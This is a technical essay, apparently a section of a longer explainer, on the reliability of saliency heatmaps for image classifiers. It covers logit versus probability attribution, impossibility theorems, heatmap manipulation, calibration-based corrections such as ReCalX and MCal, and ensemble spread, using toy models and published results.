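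Explaining the difference between two logits removes the problem, because the shared term cancels. So does explaining the probability or its logarithm, whose gradient is

∂ln *p*ᵢ/∂*x* = ∂*z*ᵢ/∂*x* − Σⱼ *p*ⱼ · ∂*z*ⱼ/∂*x*.

Mapping a logit difference and mapping a probability both have side effects. With more than two categories, a logit difference requires a second category for comparison, so the map shows why the network prefers pneumonia to, say, a collapsed lung. A probability doesn't require one, but its gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident. With two categories, this gradient equals the gradient of the logit difference times *p*(1 − *p*), a factor of 0.0475 at 95% confidence and 0.0099 at 99%. The problem of added terms leaving the probabilities unchanged does not arise in the chest X-ray network with 14 sigmoids, because each sigmoid compares its logit with a fixed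 0.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, a CNN trained on ImageNet. After a deliberate alteration to the network, heatmaps of the logits consistently highlighted the upper left corner of the image, while heatmaps of the softmax probabilities did not change. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two ordinary training runs could in principle also produce networks with equal outputs near an image but very different logit gradients.

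Srinivas and Fleuret tried to explain why the logit gradients of ordinary networks usually look sensible. They treat exp(*z*ᵢ) as a measure of how typical the image is of category *i*, and suggest that training happens to make this measure roughly correct. The gradient maps became clearer when they trained networks to improve the measure and deteriorated when they made it worse. If they are right, a logit heatmap for pneumonia partly marks what makes the image a typical pneumonia X-ray, which may include features that healthy X-rays share. They therefore advise tracking the probability or the accuracy in deletion tests instead of the logit.

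Explaining probabilities instead of logits can also change how well a method performs. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), CAM methods did better when applied to probabilities, but methods that integrate gradients along a path did better with logits.

The way a program stores the image can cause a similar problem. Suppose it stores black as −1 and white as 0, instead of 0 and 1, and the developer adjusts the model's constant so that its outputs stay the same. Gradient times input then gives every white patch a score of 0. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) found that this kind of shift changed the maps from gradient times input and from Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline on handwritten digits. It did not change the plain gradient, or Integrated Gradients when the baseline was a black image in both versions.

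### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit for every method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference in output between the image and a baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of simpler models, the model's attributions are the sums of theirs. The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition neural networks easily meet.

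The task is to infer from the attributions how the model behaves near the image, for example whether brightening patch A would raise the logit. A decision rule's sensitivity is its chance of answering correctly when the logit would rise, and its specificity is its chance of answering correctly when the logit would not. Each is measured on the model for which the rule does worst. Someone who ignores the heatmap and answers "rise" with probability *q* has a sensitivity of *q* and a specificity of 1 − *q*, which sum to 1. The theorem shows that no rule based on the attributions can guarantee a higher sum.

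A pair of small models shows how the proof works:

*z*₁ = 2*x*_A + *x*_B

*z*₂ = 3*x*_A − 5 · ReLU(*x*_A − 0.4) + *x*_B.

When A has an intensity of 0.5 and B an intensity of 1, both logits are 2. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give A and B a score of 1 each in both models, because A's term rises from 0 to 1 as A goes from black to 0.5. But brightening A to 0.6 raises the first logit to 2.2 and lowers the second to 1.8. Someone who sees only the attributions can't distinguish the two models, so they have to predict the effect of brightening A in the same way for both, and anything that makes them more likely to be right about one model makes them less likely to be right about the other.

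The general proof follows the same plan. It fixes any chosen behaviour near the image, then alters the model somewhere between the image and the baseline until the attributions come out as required. A linear model can't be changed in only one region, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The plain gradient isn't complete, and the theorem doesn't apply to it either if the question concerns only tiny changes. The gradient for A is 2 in the first model and −2 in the second, so it distinguishes them correctly. For a larger change, the most direct method is to make the change and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues show that we can use repeated queries like this to answer questions that we can't answer from the attributions.

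The theorem covers the worst case and doesn't show that most trained networks bend in the places that make these methods fail. However, the methods also performed close to chance in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on images.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation adds to the prediction itself. They start with all the functions that the model might be, given its output for one input, and remove those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining functions are less able to fit random labels. The usual measure of this ability is Rademacher complexity:

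R(F) = average over random inputs and signs of [max over *f* in F of (1/*n*) Σᵢ σᵢ · *f*(*x*ᵢ)],

where each sign σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

If all we know is that the model is a differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, its gradient at one point is never informative. We can bend any such function within a tiny neighbourhood of that point to produce the required gradient, without changing its values at the *n* inputs. The same holds for functions that follow a straight line except for tiny wiggles. SHAP draws on much more of the input space, but it is also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. This is true even for sums of one-feature trees, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly.

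Gradients become informative if both their size and their rate of change are limited. The developer can instead guarantee with each explanation that the gradient changes only slowly within a certain distance of the input. Günther and colleagues argue that without such additional information, gradient-based explanations would hardly satisfy the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions.

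Their proofs concern tabular data, and they leave images to future work. A trained image classifier is also far from an arbitrary differentiable function, so we may know enough about it for its gradient to be informative. But their definition counts any reduction in complexity as informative, however small, so even an informative gradient may be of little use to a doctor. ReLU networks also don't strictly meet the smoothness condition, because their gradients jump wherever a unit switches on or off.

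### Changing the heatmap but not the answer

Sudden jumps in the gradient also make heatmaps easy to manipulate. Take the model

*z* = 2 · min(*x*_A, *x*_B),

which a network can compute with one ReLU, since min(*a*, *b*) = *a* − ReLU(*a* − *b*). For an image with intensities of 0.50 and 0.51, the logit is 1 and the gradient is (2, 0). If we swap the two intensities, a change of less than three of the 255 brightness levels, the logit is still 1 but the gradient is (0, 2). The whole heatmap has moved from A to B.

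The images with a logit of 1 form an L-shaped line, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Moving around the corner leaves the logit unchanged but turns the gradient by 90 degrees. In a real network, the images with the same output form a surface in thousands of dimensions, and every ReLU can add creases to it.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, searched for such changes deliberately. Starting from an image *x*, they used gradient descent to find an altered image *x*′ that minimised

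‖*h*(*x*′) − target map‖² + γ · ‖output(*x*′) − output(*x*)‖²,

where *h* is the heatmap and γ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. They could give a photograph of a dog the heatmap of a cat, or make the heatmap spell out that someone had manipulated it. They tried this on 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six methods, including Integrated Gradients and LRP. The changes were barely visible, the heatmaps closely resembled their targets and the network classified every photograph as before.

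They also proved a limit on how far the gradient can turn in a network with smooth activations. If *n* is the gradient scaled to length 1, then

‖*n*(*x*) − *n*(*x*′)‖ ≤ |λ| · *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ β · *C* · *d*(*x*, *x*′),

where λ is the strongest curvature of the surface, *d* is the distance along it and *C* depends on the weights. The smooth activation is softplus, ln(1 + exp(β*u*))/β, which approaches ReLU as β grows. As it does so, the bound grows without limit and no longer rules anything out.

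The bound suggests replacing ReLU with softplus, with β around 1, only while computing the heatmap. In Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments, this largely restored the original heatmaps of manipulated images. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but took 10 to 50 times as much computation. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed heatmap instead, but this was much harder.

Smoothing makes heatmaps more stable but can hide how the model responds to very small changes. In the min example, averaging the gradient over random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives about (1.06, 0.94) for one image and (0.94, 1.06) for the other. Neither heatmap shows that a tiny change to the brighter patch has no effect. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) compared the amount of fine detail in each method's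 map with that in the plain gradient map, and used the size of the difference to estimate what they call the explanation gap. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the estimate was 0.130 for Grad-CAM, 0.017 for SmoothGrad and 0.031 for guided backpropagation, whose maps had more fine detail than the plain gradient map. The estimate is a narrow measure of faithfulness because it compares only the texture of two maps, and would be zero if they differed only in that all the attribution had moved from the left lung to the right.

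The alternative is to smooth the network itself. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained small CNNs with softplus instead of ReLU, which roughly halved the measure of fine detail in the plain gradient map, from 0.390 to 0.202. The gap is zero by definition because the map is the network's own gradient. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, gives sharper heatmaps but can make them less stable. Smoothing the network's feature maps during training restored much of the stability.

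Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a guarantee for individual pixels in a heatmap. They compute heatmaps for 100 noisy copies of an image and check whether each pixel stays among the top *K*% of scores. If it does so consistently enough, they can guarantee with 99.9% confidence that it will stay in the top *K*% of the smoothed map under any change to the image up to a fixed size. Among 12 methods tested on five ImageNet networks, RISE and LRP best combined this stability with good localization. Most other gradient-based methods had almost no certifiable pixels when applied to the input image.

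Most of the tests permitted a change with a total length of only 0.10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each value changes by less than a tenth of one brightness level. Certification also doesn't make a map faithful. At the last layer of one network, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. The pattern was very stable but located objects no better than chance.

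Someone can also change a network's heatmaps by manipulating its weights. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) continued training three standard CNNs with a loss term that rewarded misleading heatmaps. LRP, Grad-CAM and gradient maps changed radically across a whole validation set, with little loss of accuracy. A vendor could use this method to mislead a hospital that inspects heatmaps before buying a classifier. The result counts less against the heatmap methods than the softmax example does, because two networks with equal accuracy may use different evidence, in which case their heatmaps ought to differ.

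### More than one sufficient region

A heatmap gives each patch one number, which can't show how patches work together. In these three models, A and B both have an intensity of 1:

| Model | Logit with both visible | Logit with A black | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 · min(1, *x*_A + *x*_B): either patch is enough | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| *x*_A + *x*_B: each patch adds half | 2 | 1 | (1, 1) |
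| 2 · min(*x*_A, *x*_B): both patches are necessary | 2 | 0 | (1, 1) |

A doctor who saw the same heatmap for all three couldn't tell whether the diagnosis would survive the loss of A.

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) looked for such alternatives in ImageNet photographs. It divided each photograph into 49 patches and searched for minimal sufficient regions. A region is sufficient if the network keeps at least 90% of its original confidence when everything else is hidden, and minimal if no smaller part of it is also sufficient. In one photograph of a goldfinch, three different regions were each enough for a confident classification. For about 80% of the photographs, the search found a sufficient region of ten patches or fewer, roughly a fifth of the image.

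It is less clear how common the alternatives are. Shitole and colleagues report an average of about two non-overlapping regions per photograph, but this is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown, in which 79% of photographs have only one such region and about 18% have two or more. Allowing regions to share one patch raises the 18% to about 31%. The search didn't try every combination, so it may have missed some regions. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) used a different search on three networks and three datasets, and also found more than one explanation for many images.

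A structured attention graph displays several sufficient regions at once. Each starting point is one minimal region, and each branch removes a patch and shows the network's new confidence. In a study by Shitole and colleagues, 60 engineering students saw pairs of partly hidden images and chose the one the network would classify more confidently. Students with a graph answered 8.6 of 10 questions correctly on average, while those with Grad-CAM answered 5.3 correctly, little better than guessing. The comparison favored the graphs, which already show the network's confidence for other partly hidden versions of the image, but students took longer to read them.

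Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, distinguish the sufficient parts of an image from the necessary ones. In the first model in the table, each patch is sufficient and neither is necessary, while in the third model both are necessary. Their method can also find a region that the network classifies with the same confidence as the whole image. It computes all these explanations in about six seconds per image on a ResNet-50, without access to the network's internals.

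Redundant evidence also causes trouble when a developer retrains the network, because the new version may rely on the other patch. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can at once reflect each individual model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties.

### Asking a narrower question

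Defenders of heatmaps can reply that these results only count against using a map to answer a question it wasn't designed for. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* supports this by showing that eight popular methods, including LIME, occlusion, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the network with a simpler function near the image. The methods differ in which changes to the image count as near and in how the error is measured. Occlusion with black correctly shows the effect of blacking out one patch, even if it misses redundant evidence, and the plain gradient correctly shows the effect of tiny changes.

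This is a good defence of the calculations, but it leaves most of the practical problem unsolved. A doctor who sees a bright area over a lung on a saliency map wants to know whether the network would still report pneumonia without the shadow there. She is unlikely to be wondering about a tiny change in brightness. To answer her question, someone has to remove the shadow, fill the gap with something that doesn't itself affect the result, and run the network again.

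Heatmaps can still help decide what to remove. Even 49 patches have more than 500 trillion combinations, too many to try. Shitole and colleagues started their search from the patches that a heatmap scored highest, then ran the network on combinations of them to find which were sufficient.

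## How calibration affects explanations made by hiding parts of an image

Hiding parts of an image and running the network again is only informative if we can trust the network's output for partly hidden images. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly classified as "tumour". When they blacked out patches outside the tumour, the transformer switched to "healthy", although the tumour was still fully visible. A method that measures such changes would count the blacked-out patches as evidence for a tumour.

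A miscalibrated probability can distort the heatmap even when the predicted class stays the same. The first member of the toy ensemble has a logit of 3 for the intact image, 1 with patch A hidden and 2 with patch B hidden. These give probabilities of 95%, 73% and 88%, so occlusion scores A at 0.22 and B at 0.07, a ratio of about three to one. Suppose the model is overconfident and dividing its logits by a temperature of 2 corrects this. The probabilities become 82%, 62% and 73%, and the scores become 0.20 and 0.09, a ratio of about 2.3 to one. If the scores measured changes in the logit instead, the temperature would halve both and their ratio would stay at two to one.

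### Splitting a region's predictive power into three terms

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, worked out how calibration error enters an explanation. They start with global explanations, which describe how much a region matters across many images. The predictive power of a region *S* is

*v*(*S*) = average loss with everything hidden − average loss with only *S* visible,

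where the loss is cross-entropy. If *Y* is the correct label, *f*_S the network's probabilities when only *S* is visible and *f*_∅ its probabilities when everything is hidden, then

*v*(*S*) = KL(*P*_Y ‖ *f*_∅) + I(*f*_S; *Y*) − CE(*f*_S).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₖ *P*ₖ ln(*P*ₖ/*Q*ₖ), which is zero if the distributions *P* and *Q* are the same and increases as they become more different.

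The baseline bias, KL(*P*_Y ‖ *f*_∅), measures how far the network's output for a completely hidden image is from the actual label frequencies. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, the correct output for an all-black X-ray is 10%. The mutual information I(*f*_S; *Y*) measures how much information the network's output provides about the correct label when only *S* is visible. CE(*f*_S) is the calibration error on those partly hidden images, which is the average divergence between the actual label frequencies and the network's predicted probabilities.

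The formula comes from subtracting one average loss from another. With only *S* visible, the average loss is the entropy of the labels, minus the information the output gives about them, plus a penalty for misstated probabilities. With everything hidden, the output is the same for every image and gives no information about the labels, so the average loss is their entropy plus the baseline bias. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive similar decompositions for every proper loss, meaning a loss that is lowest on average when the stated probabilities are the true ones.

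An invented example shows the damage that miscalibration can do. Half the patients are ill, and the network gives a completely hidden image an 80% probability of disease. With only patch A visible, it is 98% confident in its answers but right 80% of the time. With only patch B visible, it is 70% confident and right 70% of the time. The values are in nats:

| Visible patch | Baseline bias | Mutual information | Calibration error | Predictive power |
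|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.298 | 0.118 |
| B | 0.223 | 0.082 | 0 | 0.305 |

A is more than twice as informative about the disease as B, but it has less than half of B's predictive power because the network is overconfident when given A alone.

The baseline bias is the same for both patches, so it can't affect their ranking. A calibration error of equal size for every region wouldn't affect the ranking either. Calibration errors that differ between regions can change it, and a single average over the whole test set won't reveal them.

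The formula also assumes that a completely hidden image gives no clue to its label. This is true if every hidden pixel gets the same fixed value, but if the image is hidden by blurring, a photograph of a goldfinch may still be recognisable as a bird.

### One temperature for each level of hiding

Ordinary temperature scaling fits one temperature on intact images. Decker and colleagues' method, ReCalX, fits a separate temperature for each level of hiding, which is the fraction of the image that is hidden. It works as follows:

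1. Divide the levels from 0% to 100% into ten equal bins.
2. For each bin, take a set of labelled validation images and hide random parts of them, choosing a fraction that falls in the bin. Use the same fill-in as the explanation method.
3. Find the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on these partly hidden images.
4. When computing an explanation, check how much of each altered image is hidden, and divide its logits by the temperature for that bin before the softmax.

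Decker and colleagues used 200 validation images with ten random masks per bin, which gives 2,000 partly hidden images for each temperature. A few hundred validation images gave most of the improvement, and using more than ten bins added little. Looking up the temperature typically adds milliseconds to an explanation.

The theorem requires the network to be calibrated for every choice of visible region, but ReCalX only distinguishes how much is visible. In the example above, A alone and B alone have the same level of hiding, so they must share a temperature. The best shared temperature is about 2.5, which lowers the confidence to 83% for A and 58% for B. B's answers are now underconfident, since 70% of them are right. Leaving out the baseline bias, A's predictive power is now 0.191 and B's is 0.053, so the ranking is correct. A shared temperature would be a worse compromise if the network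 were overconfident about one region and severely underconfident about another of the same size.

### Results on ImageNet

Decker and colleagues tested four networks on ImageNet: two CNNs, a vision transformer and SigLIP, a network trained on images with captions that can sort photographs into categories without further training. For each one they estimated the calibration error at different levels of hiding, using at least 5,000 samples that had played no part in fitting the temperatures. These are the largest errors when hidden pixels were set to zero:

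| Network | Uncalibrated | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

These errors are divergences in nats, not differences in percentage points. For a two-category classifier that is right 80% of the time, an error of 0.418 corresponds to a stated confidence of about 99%, 0.181 to about 96% and 0.013 to about 86%.

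Ordinary temperature scaling made the vision transformer's calibration worse, both when hidden parts were replaced with zeros and when they were blurred. With blur, its largest error rose from 0.037 to 0.056. One possible reason is that the transformer was underconfident on intact photographs. Its temperature would then be below 1, which would make it even more confident on partly hidden photographs. No single temperature can fit both cases. The error usually grew as more of the image was hidden, but ResNet50's was largest when little was hidden, so trusting predictions less as more of the image is hidden wouldn't have worked for every network.

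The fall in calibration error is convincing, though not surprising, because ReCalX minimises cross-entropy on the same kind of partly hidden images that the test uses. It doesn't by itself show that the heatmaps improve. Decker and colleagues measured the sensitivity of LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion heatmaps on 200 photographs, meaning how much a heatmap changes after a tiny change to the image. ReCalX reduced average sensitivity by 5% to 23% when the hidden parts were filled with zeros, and by 3% to 13% when they were blurred. For LIME on the vision transformer with zeros, it fell from 1.498 to 1.155. Maximum sensitivity fell from 2.649 to 1.535 for KernelSHAP on DenseNet121 but barely changed for occlusion on the same network (0.777 to 0.776). Sensitivity was lower with ReCalX in all 48 comparisons.

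The comparisons are only with the uncalibrated networks, so they don't show how much of the gain ordinary temperature scaling would have achieved. That would be useful to know for the three networks whose calibration temperature scaling improved.

### Are the recalibrated heatmaps more faithful?

Lower sensitivity is welcome, but a stable heatmap isn't necessarily faithful to the classifier. Decker and colleagues also show four photographs in which the Shapley values concentrate more on the main object after recalibration. They chose these photographs because the maps before and after recalibration differed substantially, so the examples illustrate a possible effect rather than a typical one. A map that concentrates on the object is more plausible to a human viewer, but that doesn't make it more faithful.

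The same is true of the measurements in an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025). They compared heatmaps with the regions people had marked as important for recognising the object. For Shapley values, the rank correlation rose from 0.164 to 0.240 on a DenseNet and from 0.126 to 0.172 on a vision transformer. With LIME, it rose by at most 0.017. The share of positive attribution inside a box around the object rose by at most 2.4 percentage points. They justify these measures by arguing that better calibration should favour regions that carry information about the true label, and that such regions tend to lie on the object. That is reasonable, but a faithful heatmap of the network that recognises huskies by the snow would score poorly on these measures.

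The more direct evidence comes from tabular data, where the features are columns instead of parts of an image. Decker and colleagues ranked the columns by their average Shapley values over 1,000 samples, removed the top ones and retrained the network. On a dataset about electricity, removing the three columns that ranked highest after ReCalX increased the loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the top three in the original ranking. Whenever the two rankings differed, on this and the other datasets they plotted, removing the top columns from the ReCalX ranking increased the loss more.

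Retraining is better suited to testing this theorem than to explaining an existing network, since predictive power concerns information about the correct label. But the result has little bearing on heatmaps, because a patch of an image, unlike a table column such as price, doesn't mean the same thing in every example. The upper left corner may show a bird in one photograph and sky in the next, so its average importance means little.

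### The 2022 study of ordinary calibration

*Calibrate to Interpret* (Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy, 2022), an earlier study, did test faithfulness on images. It calibrated CNNs using only intact images and compared their heatmaps before and after calibration. Some networks classified small photographs into 100 categories, while others classified dishes of food or species of birds. Some were badly calibrated at first. For a VGG16 network on the small photographs, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 20 percentage points to about 4.

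They tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, RISE and a method called Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for a mask *m* that minimises

λ · (amount hidden) + β · (roughness of the mask) + *p*(image under mask *m*).

The mask should hide as little as possible, have a smooth shape and still lower the category's probability *p*.

Calibration changed the maps from Meaningful Perturbation and RISE the most. Their deletion scores also improved, while those of the two gradient methods barely changed. Because calibration had lowered the networks' confidence, Scafarto and colleagues divided every deletion curve by its starting value. Random maps then scored about the same on the calibrated and uncalibrated versions of a network, so the division doesn't seem to have favoured the calibrated one. Meaningful Perturbation's maps also became less speckled and more stable under small amounts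 of noise. In preliminary experiments, calibration had little effect on Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT.

The gradient methods hardly changed, which makes sense. With two categories, temperature scaling multiplies the gradient of the probability by a single number, so the heatmap's pattern stays the same. With 100 categories the pattern can change, but only through the softmax weights on the other categories.

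There is another possible explanation for Meaningful Perturbation, whose result depends on the balance between λ, β and the probability. If a network is 99.9% confident, hiding a few pixels hardly lowers *p*, so the two penalties dominate. Calibration lowers the confidence and shifts that balance, much as a different λ would, and Scafarto and colleagues had not tuned the search to each network. But when they tried a range of temperatures on two networks, the best deletion score came at the temperature that calibrated the network. If calibration only shifted the balance, the best score wouldn't necessarily occur there.

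They are cautious about the result, noting that there is no agreed way to validate explanations and that deletion seems to favour methods that highlight whole regions over those that show fine detail.

Decker and colleagues argue that calibrating on intact images is insufficient. Their findings conflict less with the 2022 study than this suggests, because that study used only CNNs, and on ImageNet ordinary temperature scaling reduced the largest calibration error for both CNNs. A developer who followed the 2022 study's advice with a vision transformer could end up with a less reliable heatmap than before.

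### A bound that rules nothing out

Decker and colleagues also prove a bound for the explanation of a single image. Let φ be the actual list of *d* attributions, and φ* the list we would get if the network were perfectly calibrated for every choice of visible region. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

(1/*d*) · ‖φ − φ*‖² ≤ 2 · CE_max + √(8 ln(1/δ)),

where CE_max is the largest calibration error over all those choices. The bound seems to imply that lowering the calibration error brings an explanation closer to the ideal one.

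At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the square root is about 4.9, whatever the calibration error. But when we explain a probability with occlusion or Shapley values, each attribution is a difference between two probabilities or an average of such differences, so it lies between −1 and 1. Two attributions for the same region therefore differ by at most 2, and the left side can't exceed 4. This means the bound allows any explanation, even one that is wrong about every region, and even if the calibration error is zero. For ResNet50 with zeros, ReCalX lowers the right side from 5.73 to 4.92, which is still above 4. With perfect calibration, the right side drops below 4 only at confidence levels under about 86%, and even then the bound allows very large errors.

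The theorem is true, but it gives no reason to expect a better heatmap for an individual patient. A more useful bound follows from results in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023). If two models' probabilities never differ by more than ε on any partly hidden version of an image, the mean squared difference between their occlusion or Shapley explanations is at most 4ε², which is only 0.04 when ε = 0.1. Applying this bound here requires knowing how far the network's probabilities are from the ideal ones on the patient's image. Calibration error doesn't measure that, because it is an average over many images.

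### Does the explanation still describe the original network?

ReCalX changes the probabilities used to compute an explanation, so the explanation could describe the corrected network instead of the one the hospital uses. To address this, Decker and colleagues require the corrected output to carry as much mutual information about the correct label as the original output did, for every region *S*. They prove that a correction meets this requirement if it applies a strictly increasing or strictly decreasing function to each probability.

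Temperature scaling preserves the information in the original probabilities because we can undo it. Raising the new probabilities to the power *T* and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives back the original ones.

Preserving information is a weak requirement. A correction that swapped the probabilities of "ill" and "healthy" after every run would preserve information but reverse every diagnosis. Temperature scaling avoids this because it keeps the categories ranked in the same order. But the requirement applies to each region separately, while an explanation compares the outputs for different regions, and ReCalX may use different temperatures for them.

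Take the first toy member again, with a temperature of 1 for the intact image and 2 when one of the three patches is hidden:

| Hidden patch | Original probability | Original occlusion score | Probability after ReCalX | Score after ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | | 95% | |
| A | 73% | 0.22 | 62% | 0.33 |
| B | 88% | 0.07 | 73% | 0.22 |
| C | 95% | 0 | 82% | 0.14 |

The model doesn't use patch C, yet C now has a score of 0.14. Hiding any patch moves the image into a bin with a higher temperature, which lowers the model's confidence and raises all three scores. The ranking is still correct, but a positive score no longer means that the model used the patch.

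When an image is divided into many small patches, hiding one usually keeps the image in the lowest bin, so jumps between bins don't affect occlusion. Computing Shapley values does move the image from bin to bin as more of it is revealed. Revealing any patch can move the image across a boundary, so the jumps are spread over all the patches and probably have little effect on their ranking.

ReCalX can't change how an occlusion map ranks the squares of an image when the classifier has only two categories. Every image with one square hidden has the same amount hidden and so gets the same temperature, which means the square that lowered the probability most before calibration still does so afterwards. A dermatologist using occlusion on a benign-or-malignant classifier would see the regions in the same order, though the contrast between them might change.

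Recalibration doesn't change the network's weights, so in that sense a recalibrated heatmap still describes the original network. However, the scores now also reflect how often the network is right when part of the image is missing, which is useful to someone who wants to know where the evidence for the correct label is. Someone checking whether a classifier relies on rulers would do better to look at the uncorrected logits as well, because calibration is judged against the correct label. If rulers strongly affect the network's output but no longer predict cancer, their mutual information with the label is close to zero, and so is the predictive power they would have in a perfectly calibrated network.

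### When hidden patches favour one category

Keeping the top category fixed also limits what ReCalX can correct. In the brain scan at the start of this section, the network classified the partly hidden image as "healthy". A higher temperature could reduce the network's confidence in "healthy" towards 50%, but no temperature could change the classification back to "tumour". Sridhar and colleagues point out that ReCalX corrects confidence but not this kind of systematic skew towards one category.

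MCal replaces the logits *z* with *Wz* + *b*, where *W* is a table of weights and *b* is a list of constants. Like ReCalX, it can use a different correction for each level of hiding. For example, the constants can raise the logit for "tumour" when hiding patches has lowered it. MCal doesn't need correct labels, because it learns to reproduce the network's prediction for the intact image.

Sridhar and colleagues measured the skew by comparing how often a network chose each category for intact and for partly hidden images. On one of three collections of medical images, the divergence between these frequencies was 0.170 for the original network, 0.165 after temperature scaling and 0.009 after MCal. Temperature scaling can't change which category the network ranks first, so the difference between 0.170 and 0.165 presumably comes from chance, such as the choice of random masks.

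MCal also improved LIME and SHAP explanations of the brain scans on a test of sufficiency, which checks whether the highest-scoring patches are enough to maintain the network's original confidence. Part of that gain may come from the correction itself, since MCal learns to keep the original answer when patches are missing, regardless of how well the heatmap ranks them. MCal did not reduce accuracy, but it can change the network's answer for an individual image, which ReCalX never does, so there is less reason to think its heatmaps describe the original network.

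## How much the explanation varies between equally good models

Retraining a network from different random starting weights can change its heatmaps even if its accuracy stays the same. A doctor who sees one network's heatmap can't tell whether a bright area over the left lung would remain after retraining. To find out, a program can compute heatmaps for the same image and category from every member of an ensemble, or from many dropout runs of a single network. The explanation spread is how much these heatmaps differ.

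### Summarising many heatmaps

If *a*ᵢₜ is the attribution of pixel *i* in heatmap *t*, the mean and variance over *T* heatmaps are

*ā*ᵢ = (1/*T*) Σₜ *a*ᵢₜ

*v*ᵢ = (1/*T*) Σₜ (*a*ᵢₜ − *ā*ᵢ)².

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and the coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A percentile map sorts each pixel's attributions and picks one of them. The 5th percentile, for instance, is the value that 95% of the attributions exceed. With only three heatmaps, the lowest and highest values can stand in for a low and a high percentile. These are the results for the toy ensemble:

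| | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| Lowest value | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Highest value | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Unlike the mean, the variance distinguishes B from C. The coefficient of variation is undefined for both because their means are zero. In a real heatmap, few means are exactly zero but many are close to it, so pixels that hardly matter can have very large coefficients.

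Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) prove in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* that, for the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the average of the ensemble members' heatmaps equals the heatmap of the members' average output. A program can therefore explain the average of 100 networks without holding them all in memory at once. However, if the heatmaps explain logits, their mean explains the average logit, whereas an ensemble usually reports the average probability.

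Dropout can produce a spread that adds no information to the heatmap. Suppose we apply dropout to the patches of the first toy member, switching each off half the time and doubling it when it stays on, which keeps the average the same. A's attribution is then 0 or 4 and B's is 0 or 2, so the map of standard deviations is (2, 1, 0), the same as the heatmap. Real networks apply dropout to internal units that many pixels share, so the match won't be exact, but a dropout spread map may still look much like the heatmap.

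### From polyps to percentiles

In *Uncertainty Modeling and Interpretability in Convolutional Neural Networks for Polyp Segmentation*, Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and Jenssen (2018) studied networks that outline polyps, growths in the colon that can turn into cancer. They showed a guided backpropagation map beside a map of how much each pixel's predicted label varied over ten dropout runs. In one image, a network wrongly outlined a second polyp on a ridge of the colon, and its predictions varied strongly there. They kept the two maps separate and did not measure how much the guided backpropagation map itself varied.

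The follow-up, *Uncertainty and interpretability in convolutional neural networks* (2020), pointed out that a heatmap from a single backward pass has the same weakness as a prediction from a single forward pass. Its remedy, Monte Carlo guided backpropagation, repeats both passes with dropout on and reports the standard deviation of each pixel's modified gradient.

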